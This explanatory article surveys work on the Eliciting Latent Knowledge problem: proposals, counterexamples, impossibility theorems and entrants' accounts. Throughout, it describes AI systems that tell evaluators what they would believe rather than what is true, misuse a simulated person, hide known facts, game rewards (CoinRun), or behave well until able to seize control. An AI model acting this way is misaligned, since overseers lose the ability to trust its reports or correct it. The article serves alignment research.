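An encoder could cheat by acting as a human simulator and planting its conclusion in the simulated person's mind, and it would match all the human answers in training. But the simulated person would learn nothing useful from the AI, so their 20 steps of thinking would be wasted and the forecast would suffer. Turner noted that this argument fails if the AI can forecast perfectly without help, and suggested sometimes giving the person nearly all the thinking time.

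A more sophisticated encoder might translate accurately midway through the process, when the person's help is useful, and mistranslate at the end, when only answering questions remains. Turner proposed choosing the time and length of the handoff at random, with a fair chance of giving the person none of the time or all of it. The encoder then shouldn't be able to distinguish translations used for thinking from those used for answering. The simulated person would also think for a random number of steps before the reporter read off the answer. Otherwise, the encoder could give the person beliefs that were correct at first but then developed into something useful for the forecast and unrelated to what was happening in the vault.

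Randomness also helps with competitiveness. An AI that has practised with every share of thinking time, including none, can do all the forecasting itself after training and use the simulated person only to answer questions. It might still be somewhat less competitive if it had learned to think less efficiently to make the translation easier.

Turner accepted a counterexample from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, as decisive. In it, the encoder works out what extra cameras around the vault would show if they existed, and gives those pictures to the simulated person. In training, where people can understand what is going on, the pictures give an accurate impression of the scene, so the person's thinking should help the forecast about as much as it would with an honest translation. But if a thief's trick would deceive all of the imaginary cameras, the simulated person sees a diamond in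 every picture, even though each picture correctly shows what its camera would record. The reporter then answers that the diamond is safe when the AI knows it is gone.

A commenter asked why making the best use of a simulated person's thinking would involve explaining the situation to them. The AI might instead show the person several video clips and ask which looked most realistic, or use their mind to run unrelated calculations. Turner agreed that the design would lead to this. Turner had originally hoped that a simulated person would predict best when given honest information, but that hope faded as Turner saw how many other ways the AI could use the person.

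The Alignment Research Center described one of these in its counterexample to such designs. The AI could tell the simulated person about an imaginary vault with a computer in the corner, whose output will decide what happens next. To predict the outcome, the person has to work through the computer's program, which performs whatever calculation the AI wants done. This could be an almost ideal way for the AI to use the person's thinking time, but the person's beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

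Turner still found the proposal exciting because it defeated the basic human simulator in an interesting way. However, making it work would require ruling out every advantageous use of the simulated person except honest translation. In *ELK Proposal*, Turner estimated a 90% probability that every simple design has at least one counterexample.

### An experiment with false descriptions

Researchers have since built a system similar to these designs, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They trained one language model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. They were still readable,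 partly because the researchers first trained the models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The descriptions helped investigators find hidden behaviour in AI systems, but they also contained false details.

A later experiment, in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), changed that starting point. The experimenters asked Claude for false statements about each text instead of its best guesses. They started one pair of models on these statements, then trained the pair to reconstruct the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The second model could reconstruct the states almost as well with false descriptions. Although 99.3% of the pair's claims were implausible, meaning untrue of the text Qwen was reading, it recovered 68% of the variation in the states, against 70% for a pair with the ordinary start.

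The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. That may have been enough for much of the reconstruction, so the pair wasn't necessarily using a secret code. Another pair, trained starting from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the end of the text, recovered 67% of the variation. Even with the ordinary start, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end of training. In Anthropic's larger system, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were plausible.

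The experiment tests only whether usefulness to another AI leads to true descriptions. The ELK entrants would also have trained their reporters on questions with known answers, which should keep a reporter accurate on questions like those. They were relying on usefulness to keep the reporter honest on questions whose answers people can't check.

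## What entrants concluded about the problem and the contest

Some people who worked on ELK did not end up recommending a training method. Instead, they argued that no method could meet ARC's conditions as written, or that a solution would achieve far more than ARC had asked for. Others described what it was like to enter the contest.

### A vault reduced to three facts

An entrant who posts as throwaway8238 submitted a response in January 2022 and later published it on LessWrong. The response reduces the vault to three true-or-false values. Observable is true if the vault contains something that looks like a diamond, and Secret is true if that object is a fake. Answer is the AI's reply when a person asks whether a real diamond is there. The AI reads Observable and Secret and writes Answer. The person sees Observable and Answer but never Secret. The trainers know nothing about how the AI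 works, and their data can include only what the person could know.

| In the vault | Observable | Secret | Honest answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | True | False | True | True |
| Fake diamond | True | True | False | True |
| No diamond | False | False | False | False |

The labels never favour an honest AI over a human simulator, because the trainers can't tell a real diamond from a fake and so have no basis for labelling the two differently. If they label both "true", the human simulator matches every label and the honest AI is marked wrong on every fake. If the training data contain no fakes, the honest AI and the human simulator do equally well.

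The entrant considered marking some apparent diamonds as fake anyway, but rejected this because trainers wouldn't know in advance how common fakes were. Even knowing the rate wouldn't help. If 10 of 100 apparent diamonds are fake and the trainers label 10 at random as "false", they will on average pick one fake and nine real diamonds. That is a tenth of each group, so the labels still carry no information about Secret.

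A reader objected that an AI might give the right answers by luck. throwaway8238 agreed and narrowed the claim, saying that nobody can train an AI to give the honest answers without access to Secret. The possible outcomes include an AI that answers honestly about 99 times in a hundred and otherwise reports what the person sees.

Another reader, tailcalled, thought the reduction had removed what made the problem solvable. In ARC's version, the hidden fact is a series of events too complicated for people to follow, but a reporter might learn from simpler series that people can follow and extend what it learned to the complicated ones. A pair of true-or-false values has no simpler cases to learn from.

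In reply, throwaway8238 said the aim had been to show that entrants must give up an assumption to make any progress, and that most of the prize-winning families depended on knowing something about the AI's structure. In throwaway8238's view, eliciting knowledge from an arbitrary AI was impossible, but might be possible for an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware.

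This is closer to ARC's position than it sounds, since ARC also expected a successful method to depend on the model's structure. The three-value argument shows why labels are not enough when the AI is a black box with nothing to generalize from, but it doesn't settle whether labels on simple cases could be enough for an AI that does generalize.

### When the labels are perfect

A theorem published four years after the contest deals with that case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network that shows which facts affect which others, what the AI observes and what training rewards. The paper defines an honest AI as one that gives the answer it considers most probable, and an "evaluation simulator" as one that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. ARC's human simulator is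 an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

Let *D* be the AI's answer, *Y* the true answer and *E* the evaluator's best guess. The theorem has four conditions:

- Training rewards the AI when *D* = *E*.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so *E* = *Y* there.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside the training data.
- Training is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally on the training data, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

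An AI that matches *E* then scores as well in training as one that matches *Y*, just as a human simulator scored as well as a direct translator in ARC's vault example. Training may therefore produce either. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as working or broken. An AI trained on those labels could learn to recognize broken code, or to predict what the engineer would say. Its answers would reveal which it had learned only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

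The AIs in this theorem can model the world accurately, so they have the structure that tailcalled found missing from the three-value version. This structure makes it possible for an AI to generalize honestly, but even perfect labels don't guarantee that it will. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. It assumes that training is indifferent between honest and dishonest AIs, so it doesn't apply if real training favours honest ones, perhaps because honesty is simpler. ARC asked entrants not to rely on training happening to favour honesty.

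A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then, under some technical assumptions, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This formalizes ARC's worry about mislabelled examples.

The main result covers only feedback based on behaviour, so methods that inspect the AI's internals can fall outside it. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Such a method must still favour the honest AI over the simulator. The contest entries that penalized features of the reporter's internal computation failed to do this in ARC's worst case.

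The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch between ontologies that ARC thought central to ELK. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

### How far a concept can stretch

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post from February 2022, is about mismatched concepts. Its writers offered it as a response to ARC's request for feedback. It proposes no training method, so it was probably not a contest entry. Its writers suppose that someone has solved ELK and look for consequences that are hard to believe.

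The imagined solution takes a predictor and a set of labelled cases that people find easy to judge, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. First, the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". Second, it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, and the first guarantee ensures that this answer is correct.

Developers could then add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and find another reporter. If no reporter gives a false "yes", they can safely accept a "yes" from any of them. As long as they keep finding predictors that compute something useful for the question, the process could continue until it covers every case. A small set of easy examples would then determine what "diamond" means in situations no one has imagined.

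The post argues that this is implausible because people revise their concepts in unfamiliar situations, and how they revise them depends on what they want. One of its writers had been at a paragliding event where the group distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The group had several reasonable ways to adjust its categories and chose among them according to its goals. A reporter trained only on factual questions would have to make such choices correctly if it extended human concepts to every case. If it stopped short of such cases, it would have to know when to stop, and the post argues that this also requires knowing people's values.

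In the comments, one of the writers gave the example of a plan that turns an object into its mirror image. The owner of a diamond wouldn't mind the change, but a mirrored dog would seem perfectly healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. If asked whether the dog was healthy, a reporter would need some reason to treat this change differently from simply turning the dog around.

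On the day of the contest deadline, Miles (2022) made the central claim more briefly in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, in a note headed *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. Miles argued that factual questions might teach an AI the concepts people have now, but not how people would change them. Miles isn't on ARC's list of prize winners, but ARC didn't name the people who received honourable mentions, so the list doesn't show whether Miles entered.

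Several commenters objected to the repetition. One pointed out that a reporter can keep improving forever without covering every case. For example, a reporter that judges whether Hungarian essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases in every round but never learn to judge a harder essay. A writer of the post accepted that the guarantee should require progress on some share of the remaining cases.

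Another commenter calculated that if each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of getting through about 524,000 rounds without a mistake is roughly 10⁻²²³. The writer agreed that perfect accuracy was unreasonable and that the safety guarantee probably needed weakening. Others objected that repeating the rounds can't create information missing from the original labels. The writer agreed, but thought it was unclear how much information the labels contained and that the rounds might just be steps in extracting it.

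More seriously, the range of cases seems to change during the argument. At first the post covers only cases where the question has an objective answer, which might exclude a diamond ground to dust, but its troubling conclusion relies on cases where the answer depends on people's values. As one commenter argued, a reporter limited to clear cases would not need to make those value judgments. If the range includes unclear cases, there is little reason to expect developers to keep finding useful predictors.

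A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", so that people approved only plans that clearly kept the diamond safe. ARC's rules already excluded unclear cases, but the reporter would still have to recognize them. Refusing to judge any very sophisticated plan would help, but one writer noted that this would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* acknowledges that it does not formally prove automated ontology identification impossible. Even a proof would rule out only the automatic extension of concepts from a limited set of examples. People could still learn a model's concepts by studying it piece by piece.

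### What a solution would be worth

In an April 2022 essay, Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round, argued that anyone optimistic enough about ELK should also be optimistic about outer alignment, the problem of specifying a training goal that reflects what people want. The Alignment Research Center lists Marks as the only prize winner who proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world don't cause large changes in its answers.

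An older approach to outer alignment was to have an AI learn human values and then train a second AI to pursue them. Marks noticed that this produces two copies of human values, because the second AI also needs to understand people to predict the world. Learning only the values is difficult, but training an AI to predict accurately is comparatively easy. A sufficiently good predictor of human behaviour would presumably contain a model of what people want. Developers could use ELK to extract that model, turn it into a utility function that scores outcomes by how good they are, and train an AI to maximize the score.

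Marks didn't expect this to work, because human values are complicated and have no clear boundaries. Extracting them would be much harder than finding out whether someone had tampered with a camera. ARC focused on narrow questions like the camera one, and answering those might at least keep people safe for a while. But the more questions a method could get honest answers to, and the better people became at turning answers into a goal, the closer they would come to solving outer alignment. The argument therefore requires much more than success on ARC's vault problem.

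A commenter pointed out that choosing a good goal for an AI doesn't guarantee that the AI will pursue it. In the video game CoinRun, an AI rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. Marks replied that the essay concerned only the choice of goal, but acknowledged not having fully appreciated the point. Further training might correct such mistakes. The commenter answered that an AI could behave well until it was ready to seize control, and the training signal would show nothing wrong before then.

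### Effort, feedback and credit

The entrant who made the three-value argument had no experience in AI safety and was considering a change of career. They wanted to find out where they would stand on alignment after thinking about it for 100 hours. ARC commented briefly on a section about the experience of reading ARC's report, but not on the argument itself, and didn't answer a follow-up message. The entrant then asked LessWrong readers whether the analysis was so confused that nobody could usefully correct it.

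One reader thought ARC's reply was roughly what an intelligent but unpromising entry would get. The reader compared the entrant to people who reach the later rounds for two jobs, get neither, and decide they must be terrible candidates. throwaway8238 found the comparison helpful and concluded that a lack of detailed feedback was a weak signal at most, because ARC had so many submissions to handle.

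Another reader went through the passages that had confused them. For example, the response said that the AI's workings were unknown but seemed to define exactly how it behaved. It also discussed how likely fakes were, although ARC cared about the worst case. The reader and the entrant eventually found they agreed that some of ARC's assumptions had to be relaxed. The reader had taken this for granted and was looking for a good way to do it, while the entrant had been trying to prove it was necessary. The entrant decided that stating the shared background first would have helped.

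Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours, including several hours reading the report and several more looking for counterexamples, often on walks. Much of it felt like leisure. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had discussed AI safety at length with Christiano, and ARC gave him feedback on an early batch of ideas. So someone without a technical degree could produce prize-worthy proposals in that time, but his estimate is a poor guide to how long a newcomer without those contacts would need.

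In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, Dalrymple estimated that reading a comment by Scott Viteri had about doubled Dalrymple's chance of coming up with the idea that won a retroactive prize. Dalrymple therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the money, and believed that ARC had done so.

The figure comes from the Shapley value, which divides a shared gain by giving each person the average of what they add across every order in which people could join. Suppose the idea is worth 1 with both people, ½ with Dalrymple alone and nothing with Viteri alone. Viteri adds nothing by joining first and ½ by joining second, for an average of ¼. Viteri also won $10,000 in the first round for a separate proposal.

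Another person in that thread spent a lot of time on what seemed to be "blind alleys" but learned some basics of machine learning. Someone who entered soon after moving to Berkeley wrote a longer review and also valued the contest mostly as education. This entrant learned how ARC tests ideas and why training might produce a human simulator. People in Berkeley held weekend retreats on ELK and discussed it over meals. The entrant invited a friend there to work on it, and the friend later became a research resident at Anthropic.

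The same reviewer criticized ARC's report for not explaining how ELK fit into a wider plan for AI safety. People asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and whether the reporter would have to be dangerously intelligent. The reviewer was also unconvinced by the argument for the worst-case standard and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk. The entrant who made the three-value argument had separately complained that the report moved between the worst case and a narrower problem, making it hard to tell which assumptions were fixed. These two readers had very different backgrounds, so their similar trouble is some evidence that the report was unclear on this.

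These accounts can't show how long a typical entrant worked, how much feedback ARC usually gave, or whether the contest found the researchers ARC hoped to hire. The reviewer guessed that more than 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK, and those who felt they had gained something may have been more likely to write about it. The friend's move to Berkeley is one case of ELK drawing someone into the field, though the reviewer thought it might have happened later anyway.

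ELK appears to remain unsolved in the worst case. Friedl and colleagues offered no solution in 2026, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved. Its approach is to train models under varying qualities of oversight, in the hope that they will then behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found techniques that helped an auditor discover facts that models denied knowing, but they tested these techniques on models they had trained to hide particular facts, not on ARC's worst case.
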